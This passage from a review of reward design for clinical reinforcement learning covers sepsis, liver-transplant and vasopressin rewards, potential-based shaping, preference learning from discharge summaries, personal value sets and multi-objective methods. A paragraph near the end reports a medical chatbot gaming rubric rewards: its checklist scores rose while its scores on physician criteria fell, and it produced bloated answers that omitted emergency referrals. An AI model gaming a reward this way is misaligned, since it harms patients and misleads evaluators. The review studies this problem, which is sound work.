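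Other researchers have reused the formula or its pattern. *The Health Gym*, a collection of synthetic patient data for testing algorithms, adopts it for sepsis, and *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) builds on it. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (2023) combines changes in SOFA with survival at 90 days. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (2026) applies the pattern in the operating room. It gives +15 if the patient avoids acute kidney injury in the three days after surgery, −15 if not, and −1.75 for every step with low blood pressure. Before discounting, 18 steps of low pressure therefore reduce the total reward by 31.5, more than the 30-point difference between avoiding a kidney injury and having one.

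### A fall in predicted risk

Peng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a patient's probability of death from her current measurements, so they did not have to choose a weight for each measurement. They rewarded the policy for reducing the logarithm of the odds of death (the log-odds). If the predicted risk falls from 20% to 10%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11 and the reward is 0.81. If the risk falls from 4% to 2%, the reward is 0.71. Halving a small risk therefore earns nearly as much as halving a large one, although it would save far fewer lives. They chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range, so rewards based directly on those probabilities would have given the algorithm only slight differences to learn from.

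This reward accounts for many measurements at once, and its unit is interpretable. However, it is only as good as the predictor, which classified 73.1% of cases correctly in testing.

### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can add frequent rewards without changing which policy is best, provided they have a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out what it is. The designer first chooses a *potential*, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, such as minus the SOFA score. At each step, the policy then gets the extra reward

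F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Adding such rewards is called potential-based shaping.

Suppose a patient has a SOFA score of 6, then 7, then 4, and leaves intensive care alive. If γ is 1 and the potential is zero once the stay is over, her extra rewards are −1, +3 and +4, which total 6. If a different treatment takes her score from 6 to 10 to 15 and she dies, the extra rewards are −4, −5 and +15, which also total 6. Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total is always the starting score, which treatment cannot change. The reward for survival therefore still decides which policy is best, but the extra rewards give the algorithm feedback during the stay. The terms also cancel when γ is below 1, which is why the formula contains γ.

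Without the +15 at the moment of death, the totals would differ and the last SOFA score would become part of the training target, so the term is needed even though it looks perverse. Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary. Any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about how states and actions are connected.

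Raghu and colleagues' reward does not have this form, because it has no correction at the end of the stay, has no discount factor inside the difference, and applies tanh to the change in lactate. As a result of the tanh, the policy receives 2.00 if a patient's lactate falls from 6 to 2 in a single step, but 6.09 if it falls by 1 in each of four steps. The reward therefore favors the slower recovery by about 4 points, more than a quarter of the reward for survival, though nobody intended this. Applying tanh to the lactate level and then taking the difference would have capped the reward just as well and avoided the problem.

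Peng and colleagues' reward is closer to the form that Ng and colleagues describe, since it is a difference between two values of the same function and lacks only the discount factor. But they use it without a separate reward for survival. Without discounting, the rewards over a stay add up to the predicted log-odds of death at the start minus those at the last observation, so the policy learns to reduce the last prediction. Riachi and colleagues object that the predictor learned these risks from patients under clinicians' care, and the same state may carry a different risk under another policy. Low blood pressure, for instance, may look fairly safe in the records because doctors nearly always correct it. Adding the prediction to a survival reward in Ng and colleagues' form would avoid this problem, because even a bad predictor would then leave the best policy unchanged, but when the prediction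 is the whole reward, the policy learns the predictor's errors.

Some designers may want organ failure to count for its own sake, since a survivor whose kidneys have failed is worse off than one whose kidneys work. They should then depart from potential-based shaping and defend the weight they give to organ failure, which is a value judgment. Raghu and colleagues, however, state that their objective is survival, and for that purpose potential-based shaping is the safer choice. It does not guarantee a good policy from limited records, because the proof applies to the best possible policy, not to the one an algorithm finds in 15,000 hospital stays.

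### How far policies move with the reward

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation*, compared sepsis policies with and without intermediate rewards. They first trained a neural network to place each patient state inside a ball, near the center if the patient was likely to survive and near the edge if close to death. The squared distance from the center, d, is a risk score between 0 and 1. It identified patients within 24 hours of death better than SOFA, with a discrimination of 0.83 against 0.72. One of their rewards is 0.375 times the fall in d at each step. The other is ten times as large and also penalizes leaving the patient in a risky state.

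The choice of reward changed how often the policy recommended treatment. Clinicians gave neither fluids nor vasopressors in 27.78% of states. A policy trained with rewards only at the end of the stay recommended neither in 52.68% of states, or 65.00% when the researchers averaged the value estimates of several networks before choosing the dose. With intermediate rewards, the share was between 18% and 32%.

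Nanayakkara and colleagues think the policies with intermediate rewards fit medical knowledge better. They are probably right that withholding treatment in half of all states is a warning sign. Peng and colleagues saw something similar in a policy that copied the treatment of comparable survivors. It withheld both drugs about twice as often as clinicians did, and they suspect that untreated patients in the records were healthier. But it is unclear whether the intermediate rewards made the difference, because the versions that used them also reduced the final reward for survivors who were still at risk. A patient released with d at 0.4 earned 9 instead of 15, while the smaller intermediate reward adds up to at most 0.375 over an undiscounted stay.

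Off-policy evaluation cannot settle which reward is better, because each evaluation assumes a fixed reward. Researchers can partly get around this by agreeing to evaluate every policy with the same reward. Sukovic and Radanovic, for example, evaluated all their policies with +1 for discharge and −1 for death, whatever reward they had trained on. This works for people who accept survival as the standard for comparison.

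Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, used estimated mortality to compare seven rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of changes in some set of measurements, with weights that an algorithm inferred from the records. One set contains SOFA and quick SOFA, a shorter bedside version. Another contains mean arterial pressure and lactate, which doctors use to diagnose septic shock. The last contains the oxygen pressure in the blood and the time blood takes to clot, which a decision tree had picked out as the most important for mortality. Yu and Huang estimated the following death rates:

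| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA, quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure, lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen, clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood pressure, lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, oxygen, clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen, clotting time | 11.3% |
| All of them | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' actual treatment | 14.5% |

The policies trained on the best and worst rewards differ by 59 deaths per 1,000 patients. Blood pressure and lactate gave the worst policy when used alone but the best when combined with oxygen and clotting time, which would have been hard to predict from the separate results. The policy trained on SOFA and quick SOFA did no better than the clinicians, and adding these scores to the best reward made it worse. The 11.3% estimate is probably too optimistic, since it is the lowest of seven from a single database.

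Roggeveen and colleagues tested their policies for sensitivity to the reward. The policies choose the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The intermediate reward measures how well the lungs take up oxygen and remove carbon dioxide, and the final reward combines survival, length of stay and discharge destination. Nobody knows how much weight the intermediate reward should have relative to the final one, so the researchers trained models with six weightings, from 0.25 to 8. They derived two policies from each of the 69,120 models, one free to choose any setting and one restricted to small changes from the current setting.

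Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under the reward they had trained on. The researchers evaluated each of them under the other five weightings, and 44% failed. This filter takes little compute and is useful because a policy that looks good under only one arbitrary weighting shouldn't be used on patients. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because all six weightings use the same components and the test cannot detect a component that is wrong or missing. The researchers stress that each component has to be clinically desirable by itself. They also found a model that scored well under all the weightings but was biased against a combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure.

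### A smoother SOFA

SOFA changes in whole points, which makes it a crude measure of progress. *TECM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of platelets, which help blood clot. Counts of 149 and 102 both score 1 point, while 99 scores 2. A policy trained on SOFA is therefore penalized a full point for a drop from 102 to 99, but not at all for the much larger drop from 149 to 102. *TECM* replaces the steps with smooth curves, in a version called cxSOFA. On the platelet curve, 149 scores 0, 102 scores 0.94 and 99 scores 0.99, so most of the penalty now falls on the larger drop.

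The reward at each step is the fall in cxSOFA, with −15 at the step before a death. Liu and colleagues used this reward to train policies for dosing heparin, a drug that prevents clots, in patients with sepsis after abdominal surgery. They estimate that the best policy would cut mortality from 1.83% to 0.74% and the average hospital stay from 11.11 to 9.42 days. With so few deaths, a handful of patients could change the mortality estimate considerably. Part of their evaluation also classifies doctors' treatments as good or bad by how often the score improved, so the same kind of score is used in both training and evaluation. Smoothing fixes the jumps between points but not the score's other weaknesses. For example, doses of norepinephrine still raise it.

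### Matching livers to patients

Outside intensive care, *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* (Melehy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward on MELD, the score for severe liver disease. Each time a patient on the waiting list gets a new MELD score, the policy considers one available liver and decides whether to transplant it, keep the patient waiting or take the patient off the list. The reward is +1 for a successful transplant or for removing a patient who has recovered, −1 for removing a patient who has died or become too sick for surgery, and −4 for a transplant if the liver fails or the patient dies within a year. The researchers treat a failed transplant as the worst outcome because it effectively loses at least two lives, since somebody else could have had the liver.

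The reward for waiting depends on how MELD changes before the next measurement:

(MELD now − MELD next) × min(MELD next, 24) / 24

The policy gets an additional 1 point for declining a liver that in reality later failed, and 0.25 for declining one that hospitals discarded. The formula uses 24, the patients' median MELD score, to give changes less weight when MELD is low. As the formula stands, the MELD term is surprisingly large. A rise from 20 to 24 subtracts 4 points, as much as a failed transplant and four times as much as a death on the waiting list. A fall from 20 to 18 adds 1.5, more than a successful transplant. As with lactate in the sepsis formula, the short-term measurement can outweigh the outcome it was supposed to support.

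Melehy and colleagues tried 48 combinations of the other weights and kept the one that gave the best results. A search like this is a reasonable way to tune an algorithm, but whoever chooses the measures of success still has to decide how many deaths on the waiting list are as bad as one failed transplant.

The researchers used the records of 43,595 American patients. In the test data, the policy avoided 73% of the pairings that had failed and preserved 93% of the successful transplants. It also found a possible donor for 47% of the patients who had died or become too sick while waiting. However, it assigned about 6,927 transplants, compared with the 5,334 that hospitals had performed, partly because it could give the same liver to more than one patient. When the researchers allowed each liver to be used only once, the policy still assigned about 7,382 transplants, but it drew on a less restricted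 pool of donors than the real one. Some of the estimated benefit therefore depends on livers that these patients could not have received, and the researchers say that the model is not ready for use.

### When to start vasopressin

OVISS, the policy for adding vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock, has the most extensive validation of the recent examples. Kalimouttou and colleagues rewarded it for a mix of survival and short-term improvement. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive care studies, lists the points:

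- −20 for death
- +1 for every hour the patient survives
- +3 if SOFA falls within six hours
- +1 if lactate falls within six hours
- +1 if low blood pressure reaches 65 mmHg within four hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose falls within four hours

The Bottom Line notes that, on survival points alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44, because 44 hourly points minus 20 for death equals 24. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, about 22.8 points against 21.4. The records also stop once a patient has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, so patients who recover quickly stop earning hourly points sooner. Crediting survivors with the remaining hours, up to the study's limit of 120, would remove this flaw. The Bottom Line also objects that the reward counts future improvements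 twice, since the algorithm already adds up later rewards.

The resulting policy would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also start the drug at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so starting it tends to gain the point for a lower dose whether or not the patient benefits. Kalimouttou and colleagues judged the policy by deaths as well as by the reward, and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were also about half as high when decisions matched, but the use of mechanical ventilation did not differ.

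The mortality result depended on how the researchers set up the training. It was no longer statistically significant when they weighted every component of the reward equally, used two-hour steps, or lowered the discount factor to 0.95, which gave an odds ratio of 0.91 with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The Bottom Line considers the original reward points arbitrary because they reflect neither clinical absolutes nor patients' preferences. A result that loses significance under another reasonable set of points is weak support for treating nearly three times as many patients.

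Some independent evidence supports starting vasopressin earlier. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that guidelines recommend adding it at norepinephrine doses of about 0.25 to 0.50. In VANISH, a randomized trial, doctors started it at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, and patients who got it early needed less kidney support. The best timing is still uncertain, according to the review, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside.

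## The case for learning the target from patients and clinicians

Anyone who writes a reward by hand has to put a number on every trade-off, and several of the formulas for sepsis and liver transplantation contain trade-offs that nobody intended. Supporters of learned targets think designers should ask people to compare cases instead. An intensive care doctor may not know how many points a fall in lactate is worth compared with a day on a ventilator, but she can read two patients' records and say whose treatment went better. An algorithm can then search for a reward that fits many such judgments.

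Suppose two patients survive septic shock. One walks out of the hospital after nine days, and the other leaves after seven weeks with a breathing tube in her neck and kidneys that no longer work. A reward of +100 for survival gives both outcomes the same score, though almost any doctor or patient would say the first was better.

### Inferring goals from decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the decisions clinicians made would have been the best ones. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) applies it to vasopressors in sepsis, because it is hard to get clinicians to list everything they consider. Researchers could also use the inferred reward to check whether clinicians' actual goals match the ones they state.

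Suppose a doctor values each 1 mmHg of added blood pressure at one point, and subtracts w points for every 100 ml of fluid that collects in the lungs. For one patient, an infusion would raise the pressure by 10 but put 100 ml in the lungs, while a vasopressor would raise it by 8 with no extra fluid. She chooses the vasopressor, so 8 > 10 − w, and w is more than 2. For another patient, the infusion would raise the pressure by 15, with the other numbers unchanged. She chooses the infusion, so 15 − w > 8, and w is less than 7. Any value between 2 and 7 is consistent with both decisions.

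Observing more decisions narrows the range of rewards that could explain them, but cannot single out one. Riachi and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, since every decision would then be equally good. Researchers can instead estimate how probable each set of weights is. In an example that Riachi and colleagues describe, an algorithm did this for seven weights in a reward for managing ventilators. The resulting policy matched clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a baseline policy, so agreement with clinicians gave no reason to prefer the inferred reward.

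A simpler method, imitation learning, copies clinicians' decisions directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) points out that it also copies their imperfections, whereas an algorithm that infers their goals may find better ways to reach them. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) uses inferred goals to flag decisions where most clinicians would probably have chosen something else. Policies trained without those decisions earned consistently more reward for patients with low blood pressure, but the effect was uneven for patients with sepsis.

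Learning the target from clinicians' decisions can correct occasional lapses, but not mistakes that most clinicians share. If most clinicians habitually give too much fluid, the learned target will favor the excess, and the algorithm will flag the few who give less.

### Comparing whole courses of treatment

Preference learning does not assume that clinicians acted well, only that someone can tell a better course of treatment from a worse one. The algorithm fits a reward that predicts these comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

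P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the return of course A under the learned reward. Suppose a neural network currently gives A a return of 1.2 and B a return of 1.7. The formula then gives a 38% probability that a clinician prefers A. If she prefers A, training raises the rewards for the states and treatments in A and lowers the rewards for those in B. Once the returns are 2.4 for A and 0.9 for B, the probability is 82%.

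The learned reward provides a number at every step, but it is still learned from only one judgment per stay, just as survival gives only one outcome per stay. The network has to infer from many pairs which doses affected those judgments.

Clinicians' time is expensive, so Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used judgments that hospitals already had. They took 25,370 intensive care stays with sepsis from one American hospital, along with the discharge summaries in which doctors had described each patient's illness, treatment and recovery. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the summaries and scored each stay:

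- 1: died after a rapid and possibly avoidable deterioration
- 2: died after a long or largely irreversible decline
- 3: survived with severe unresolved complications or near the end of life
- 4: survived with partial recovery
- 5: survived with good recovery

The model also gave each summary a relevance rating, from 0 to 1, for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores and trained a reward network on a modified Bradley–Terry formula, which weights each pair by the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. For example, a 5 and a 3 with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44, while a 5 and a 4 with ratings of 0.5 each have a weight of 0.25.

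To check the language model, three clinicians on the research team scored 150 summaries using the same scale. Two clinicians gave the same score 73.6% of the time and were within one point 99.8% of the time. The model matched a clinician 72.2% of the time and was within one point 98.9% of the time. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and penalizes large differences more, was 0.917 between clinicians and 0.910 between the model and clinicians, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 0.684 and 0.661 respectively.

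The model therefore seems to read a summary about as well as a clinician. The figures are weaker evidence that people reliably recognize good treatment, because the biggest division on the scale is between patients who died and those who survived, and readers can normally see which happened from the summary.

The scale also contains value judgments. Any survivor scores higher than anyone who died, and a slow death scores higher than a sudden one. Under the model's instructions, a patient who newly depends on dialysis at discharge should usually get a 3. Some patients would reject these rankings. The researchers still wrote part of the target by hand, in words instead of coefficients.

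### Results against the standard rewards

Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm to train policies on the learned reward and on three standard ones: survival, SOFA with lactate, and NEWS2, an early-warning score based mainly on vital signs. They measured how far clinicians' doses were from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse when the distance was larger. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity. The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance increases by one standard deviation.

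| Policy trained on | Days without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved | Odds of death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | −0.84 | +7.79 | +62% |
| Survival | −0.62 | +5.12 | +65% |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | +5.35 | +65% |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | +6.46 | +36% |
| Nothing (random doses) | +0.21 | −4.17 | −1% |

Departing from the policy trained on the learned reward was associated with the largest loss of support-free days and the longest delay in recovering from shock. The association with mortality was about the same as for the policies trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate. The researchers repeated the analysis with 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, retraining the policies on the local data. Departing from the learned-reward policy again had the strongest association with support-free days (−0.59, compared with −0.52 for survival) and with shock resolution (5.64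 hours, compared with 4.44), but a slightly weaker one with mortality.

Tan and colleagues say that these are associations and do not show what the policies would cause. The results for random doses give a specific reason for caution, because ignoring random advice should make no difference, yet patients whose treatment was further from it recovered from shock about four hours sooner. This is probably because clinicians mostly gave low doses or none, so the patients furthest from the random doses were often those who needed little treatment. A policy that tends to recommend low doses would look better for the same reason, since the patients whose treatment was close to its advice would be the healthier ones.

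The two recovery measures also depend on treatment by definition. A day on vasopressors does not count as free of organ support, and shock does not count as resolved until the vasopressors stop. A policy that recommends few vasopressors will therefore tend to look good on both. The learned reward had no advantage on mortality, which is not defined by treatment.

The same problem could affect the reward itself. Its inputs include the doses, so the network may wrongly attribute the severity of patients' illness to the vasopressors they received. In less severely ill patients, the learned reward was consistently lower at higher doses, which may reflect either this error or sensible restraint in dosing.

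A discharge summary is also the hospital's own account of the stay, and nobody asked the survivors whether they thought their recovery was good. The summary may leave out a complication that the doctors considered minor, or distress that they did not notice. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can inherit biases from the notes and the language model.

### A patient's own weights

Standard value sets combine the answers of many people. *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* (Schneider, 2023) describes an online tool that instead produces a complete EQ-5D-5L value set for one person, in about nine minutes on average. The respondent first rates how much health someone with slight, moderate or severe problems has left. She then ranks the questionnaire's five dimensions by how bad the worst level of each would be. Removing the problem she ranked worst is worth 100 points,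 and she scores the removal of each of the other four relative to that. Finally, the tool places death on her scale, usually by finding a health state she considers about as bad as being dead.

Schneider and his coauthors used the tool with 874 people in the UK and found that their preferences varied widely. While 61% would rather be dead than in the worst state the questionnaire can describe, the other 39% preferred that state to being dead. The average value of having severe problems on every dimension was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.60. Age, sex, income, religion, experience of illness and other recorded characteristics together explained only 8.5% of the differences between people, so a separate value set for a group such as older women would improve little on the national average. Any scale that ranks every survivor above everyone who died also contradicts the preference of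 the 61%.

Some of this variation is noise. In a separate task, the personal value sets correctly predicted 78% of people's choices between pairs of health states. In a pilot with 50 people, 30 gave weights that contradicted the ranking they had just given, although interviews suggested that some did this deliberately. With an earlier version of the tool, 19 of 50 people changed their answer about whether the worst state was worse than death when the question was put a different way. *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* reports usable value sets for 60 of 61 people from varied backgrounds, but describes an interviewer's help as essential.

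*Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput, 2026) simplifies the tool for use during a consultation. Its example is a patient with severe depression, moderate difficulty with self-care, and slight problems with pain and everyday activities. Her current health is worth 0.63 by her own weights. Her doctor enters the state he thinks most likely in three months under each option, and the spreadsheet calculates a value of 0.54 without treatment, 0.60 with medication and 0.69 with cognitive behavior therapy. The medication would relieve her depression more than the therapy, but its side effects would increase her pain and interfere with her activities.

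On these predictions, medication is better than therapy only if a patient gives more weight to depression than to pain and activities combined. This patient gave depression 70 points and the other two a total of 125. A patient who gave depression 100 and the others 40 each should choose the medication. The spreadsheet ignores uncertainty because the doctor enters only one future state per treatment, and Dowie and colleagues have not yet tested it in a trial.

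A learned policy can use a patient's weights in a similar way. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*, estimate from a questionnaire how much a patient cares about a treatment's effectiveness compared with its side effects. If p is the estimated weight on effectiveness, the reward at each stage is

p × effectiveness + (1 − p) × freedom from side effects

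Suppose a strong drug scores 8 for effectiveness and 3 for freedom from side effects, while a mild one scores 5 and 7. If the weight on effectiveness, p, is 0.7 and the rest goes to freedom from side effects, the strong drug scores higher overall, 6.5 to 5.6. If p is 0.4, the mild one scores higher, 6.2 to 5.0. The policy takes the questionnaire answers as an input, so researchers do not have to retrain it for every patient, and a patient can answer differently at a later stage of treatment. The earlier *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) also treats preferences as hidden weights and allows more than two outcomes. Zhong and Wang tested their policy only in simulations, where they could set the patients' true preferences. With real patients, a poor questionnaire would give the policy the wrong target, and researchers would have no true preferences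 to check it against.

### Checklists written by physicians

Developers of medical chatbots also learn targets from physicians, often as rubrics, or checklists of what a good answer should contain. For *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians corrected and extended draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. Training a small language model on these rubrics raised its score from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hardest part of HealthBench, a test that marks answers against physicians' criteria. Before the rubrics were written, three physicians had judged which of two answers to each question was better. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. They agreed less often, 60% to 64% of the time, with the users who had originally compared the answers. The target therefore depends on who judges, and physicians' judgments are an imperfect substitute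 for those of the people they advise.

A learned score is still a single number, and a system can optimize it too far. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites experiments in which optimizing a learned reward beyond a certain point worsened results on a more trusted measure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics raised a language model's score on HealthBench's detailed checklists from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The reward added up points for individual items, so a reminder to drink water could make up for a missing emergency referral. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

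The researchers then grouped related items, gave credit only if an answer met every item in a group, and added conditions that voided the credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8. The untrained model still scored much higher, and its cautious answers had left out much of what the checklists asked for. The researchers could detect the problem because others can judge a chatbot's new answers immediately, but when a sepsis policy recommends an untried treatment, there is no discharge summary to score.

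## The case against a single training target

Training a policy on QALYs, survival or clinicians' judgments gives it a single number to maximize. Pluralists object because patients want different things from treatment, and they think patients should choose for themselves. They would instead keep outcomes such as symptoms and side effects separate, or set limits on some of them, and leave the final decision to the patient and the doctor.

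### One ranking for patients who differ

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, makes the argument about Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It sorted a patient's options into recommended ones, ones to consider and ones to avoid, and ranked them by statistics on disease-free survival. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. The best treatment depends on the patient's values as well as the medical facts, so two patients in the same condition may be right to choose differently.
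2. Patients' values do differ. One person with a terminal disease chooses palliative care, and another chooses more chemotherapy.
3. A program that ranks treatments has to rank them by some standard. Watson used the same one for everybody, which McDougall describes as maximizing lifespan, and gave users no sign that this was a value judgment.
4. The ranking may therefore be wrong for patients who do not share that standard, and neither they nor their doctors may notice.

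A doctor and patient can still discuss the list and choose a lower-ranked option. McDougall replies that the patient's values should determine the ranking, and that reacting to a finished list gives the patient too small a part. She would worry more about a program that gave only one recommendation, as most sepsis policies do.

Ezio Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, objects that Rosalind McDougall fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. If a program only reports which treatment gives the longest disease-free survival, the patient is free to care about something else. This objection is fair for a program that states its standard, but weaker for a vasopressor policy, because a doctor can't tell from a recommended dose which outcome the policy was trained to improve or which others it would sacrifice.

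McDougall objects to a fixed standard, not to all training targets. She asks for "value-flexible" systems that rank treatments by each patient's own values. A policy that takes the patient's preference weights as an input, like Zhong and Wang's, would largely satisfy her, although it still maximizes a single number for each patient.

A diagnostic program can impose values too. In a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, which Stanford HAI describes, the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors use the example of breast cancer screening. An AI system estimates the probability that a scan shows cancer, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the woman comes back for a biopsy. If missing a cancer is k times as bad for her as an unnecessary biopsy, she should come back when

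p > 1 / (k + 1)

where p is the probability of cancer. A woman who considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad should return at any probability above 5%, while one who considers it four times as bad should return only above 20%. If the system estimates 10%, the right advice for one woman is wrong for the other.

Creel and her co-authors want developers either to show doctors the probability or to adjust the threshold to the patient's answers on a questionnaire about risk. When they surveyed American patient groups, most respondents worried about doctors or algorithms handling uncertainty without considering patients' values. The co-authors concede that answers may depend on the wording of the questions, and that patients with no preference still need a sensible default.

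### What the patient's own number leaves out

Pluralists doubt that one number is enough, even when it comes from the patient. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has said she does not want dialysis under any circumstances. A designer can subtract 50 points for dialysis, but if dialysis adds an expected 60 points through better survival, the policy will still recommend it. Her doctor would treat the refusal as final. The designer can make it final for the policy too by removing dialysis from the possible actions, but this is a rule outside the reward.

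Goals also change during an illness. A teacher with lung cancer may accept harsh chemotherapy in March because he wants to finish the school year, then stop in July to spend the summer at home. A policy that uses the weights he gave his goals in March plans his later treatment as if those goals will be the same in July. He can update the weights when he changes his mind, but by then he has already had treatments that the policy chose on the assumption that his goals would not change. McDougall asks whether an AI system could adapt to such changes and leaves the question open.

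Context is harder to write down. A patient who usually dreads false alarms may care most about not missing a cancer if her sister has just died of it. Creel and her co-authors would let patients override their usual answers in such cases. But some patients work out what they want only by talking to a doctor, who may question their first answer, so a questionnaire they fill in beforehand cannot record it.

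### The best treatment for every weighting

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, worked out how to postpone the choice of weights until after training. With two outcomes, the reward is

r(s, a, δ) = (1 − δ) × r₀(s, a) + δ × r₁(s, a)

Here r₀ and r₁ are the rewards for the two outcomes when a patient in state s gets treatment a, and δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the weight on the second outcome. Designers normally choose δ before training. Lizotte and colleagues instead compute the best treatment for every value of δ at once.

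They illustrate this with four treatments. Suppose the first outcome is relief from symptoms and the second is freedom from side effects, with higher scores better for both:

| Treatment | Symptom relief | Freedom from side effects | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

The total for A is 0.8 − 0.6δ and the total for B is 0.5 + 0.1δ, so they are equal when δ is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Treatment D is worse than B on both outcomes, so the doctor can rule it out without asking the patient. Plotting one outcome against the other gives a trade-off curve. Moving from A to B reduces symptom relief by 0.3 and increases freedom from side effects by 0.4, while moving from B to C reduces relief by another 0.3 and increases freedom from side effects by only 0.1. Many patients would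 find these trade-offs easier to think about than a value of δ.

When there are several decisions in a row, the algorithm works backward from the last one. The best achievable total, plotted against δ, is a line made of straight pieces, with a corner wherever the best treatment changes. Averaging over the states a patient might reach next keeps the pieces straight, so the algorithm needs exact values only at the corners. In principle there could be far too many corners. For simulated trials with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three stages, the worst case was about 15 million, but the researchers typically found about 3,200, and the calculation took less than seven seconds.

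*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) applies its method to data from patients in CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The trial assigned most patients at random to one of five drugs, and those who stopped taking it could enter a second phase with another random assignment. Random assignment avoids a problem with hospital records, where sicker patients tend to get stronger treatment. The paper uses three rewards, for symptoms, body weight and quality of life, each expressed as a percentile.

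For new patients, olanzapine was the best drug if only symptoms mattered and ziprasidone if only weight did. Perphenazine and quetiapine were never best, whatever the relative importance of the two. For patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms, clozapine was best unless they cared very strongly about weight. Among patients who had switched because of side effects, the relative importance of symptoms and quality of life rarely affected the recommendation once the importance of body weight was fixed. Lizotte and colleagues suspect this is because drugs that control symptoms also improve daily life. A doctor could therefore learn most of what she needs to know by asking how much the patient minds gaining weight.

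A poster by the same researchers, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, suggests how to explain such results to a patient. The doctor would recommend a particular treatment if the patient would give up as many as seven points of symptom reduction for one point of better functioning. A patient near the boundary between two drugs also learns that the choice is close, and can choose based on something else, such as the dosing schedule.

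The clozapine result does not account for toxicity, which was not one of the three rewards, even though clozapine is much more toxic than the other drugs and doctors treat it as a last resort. Patients can choose the weights, but only for outcomes that researchers have selected. The method also assumes that a patient's weights stay the same in both phases, so it would plan the teacher's chemotherapy no better than an ordinary policy. A triangle on paper can show the best drug for every weighting of three outcomes, but there is no such simple picture for ten.

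### Limits instead of weights

A designer can also maximize one outcome and set limits on the others. For example, the policy could aim for the highest survival rate without putting more than 5% of patients on dialysis. Lizotte and colleagues mention a related approach, in which the algorithm steers the long-run averages of several rewards toward an acceptable region.

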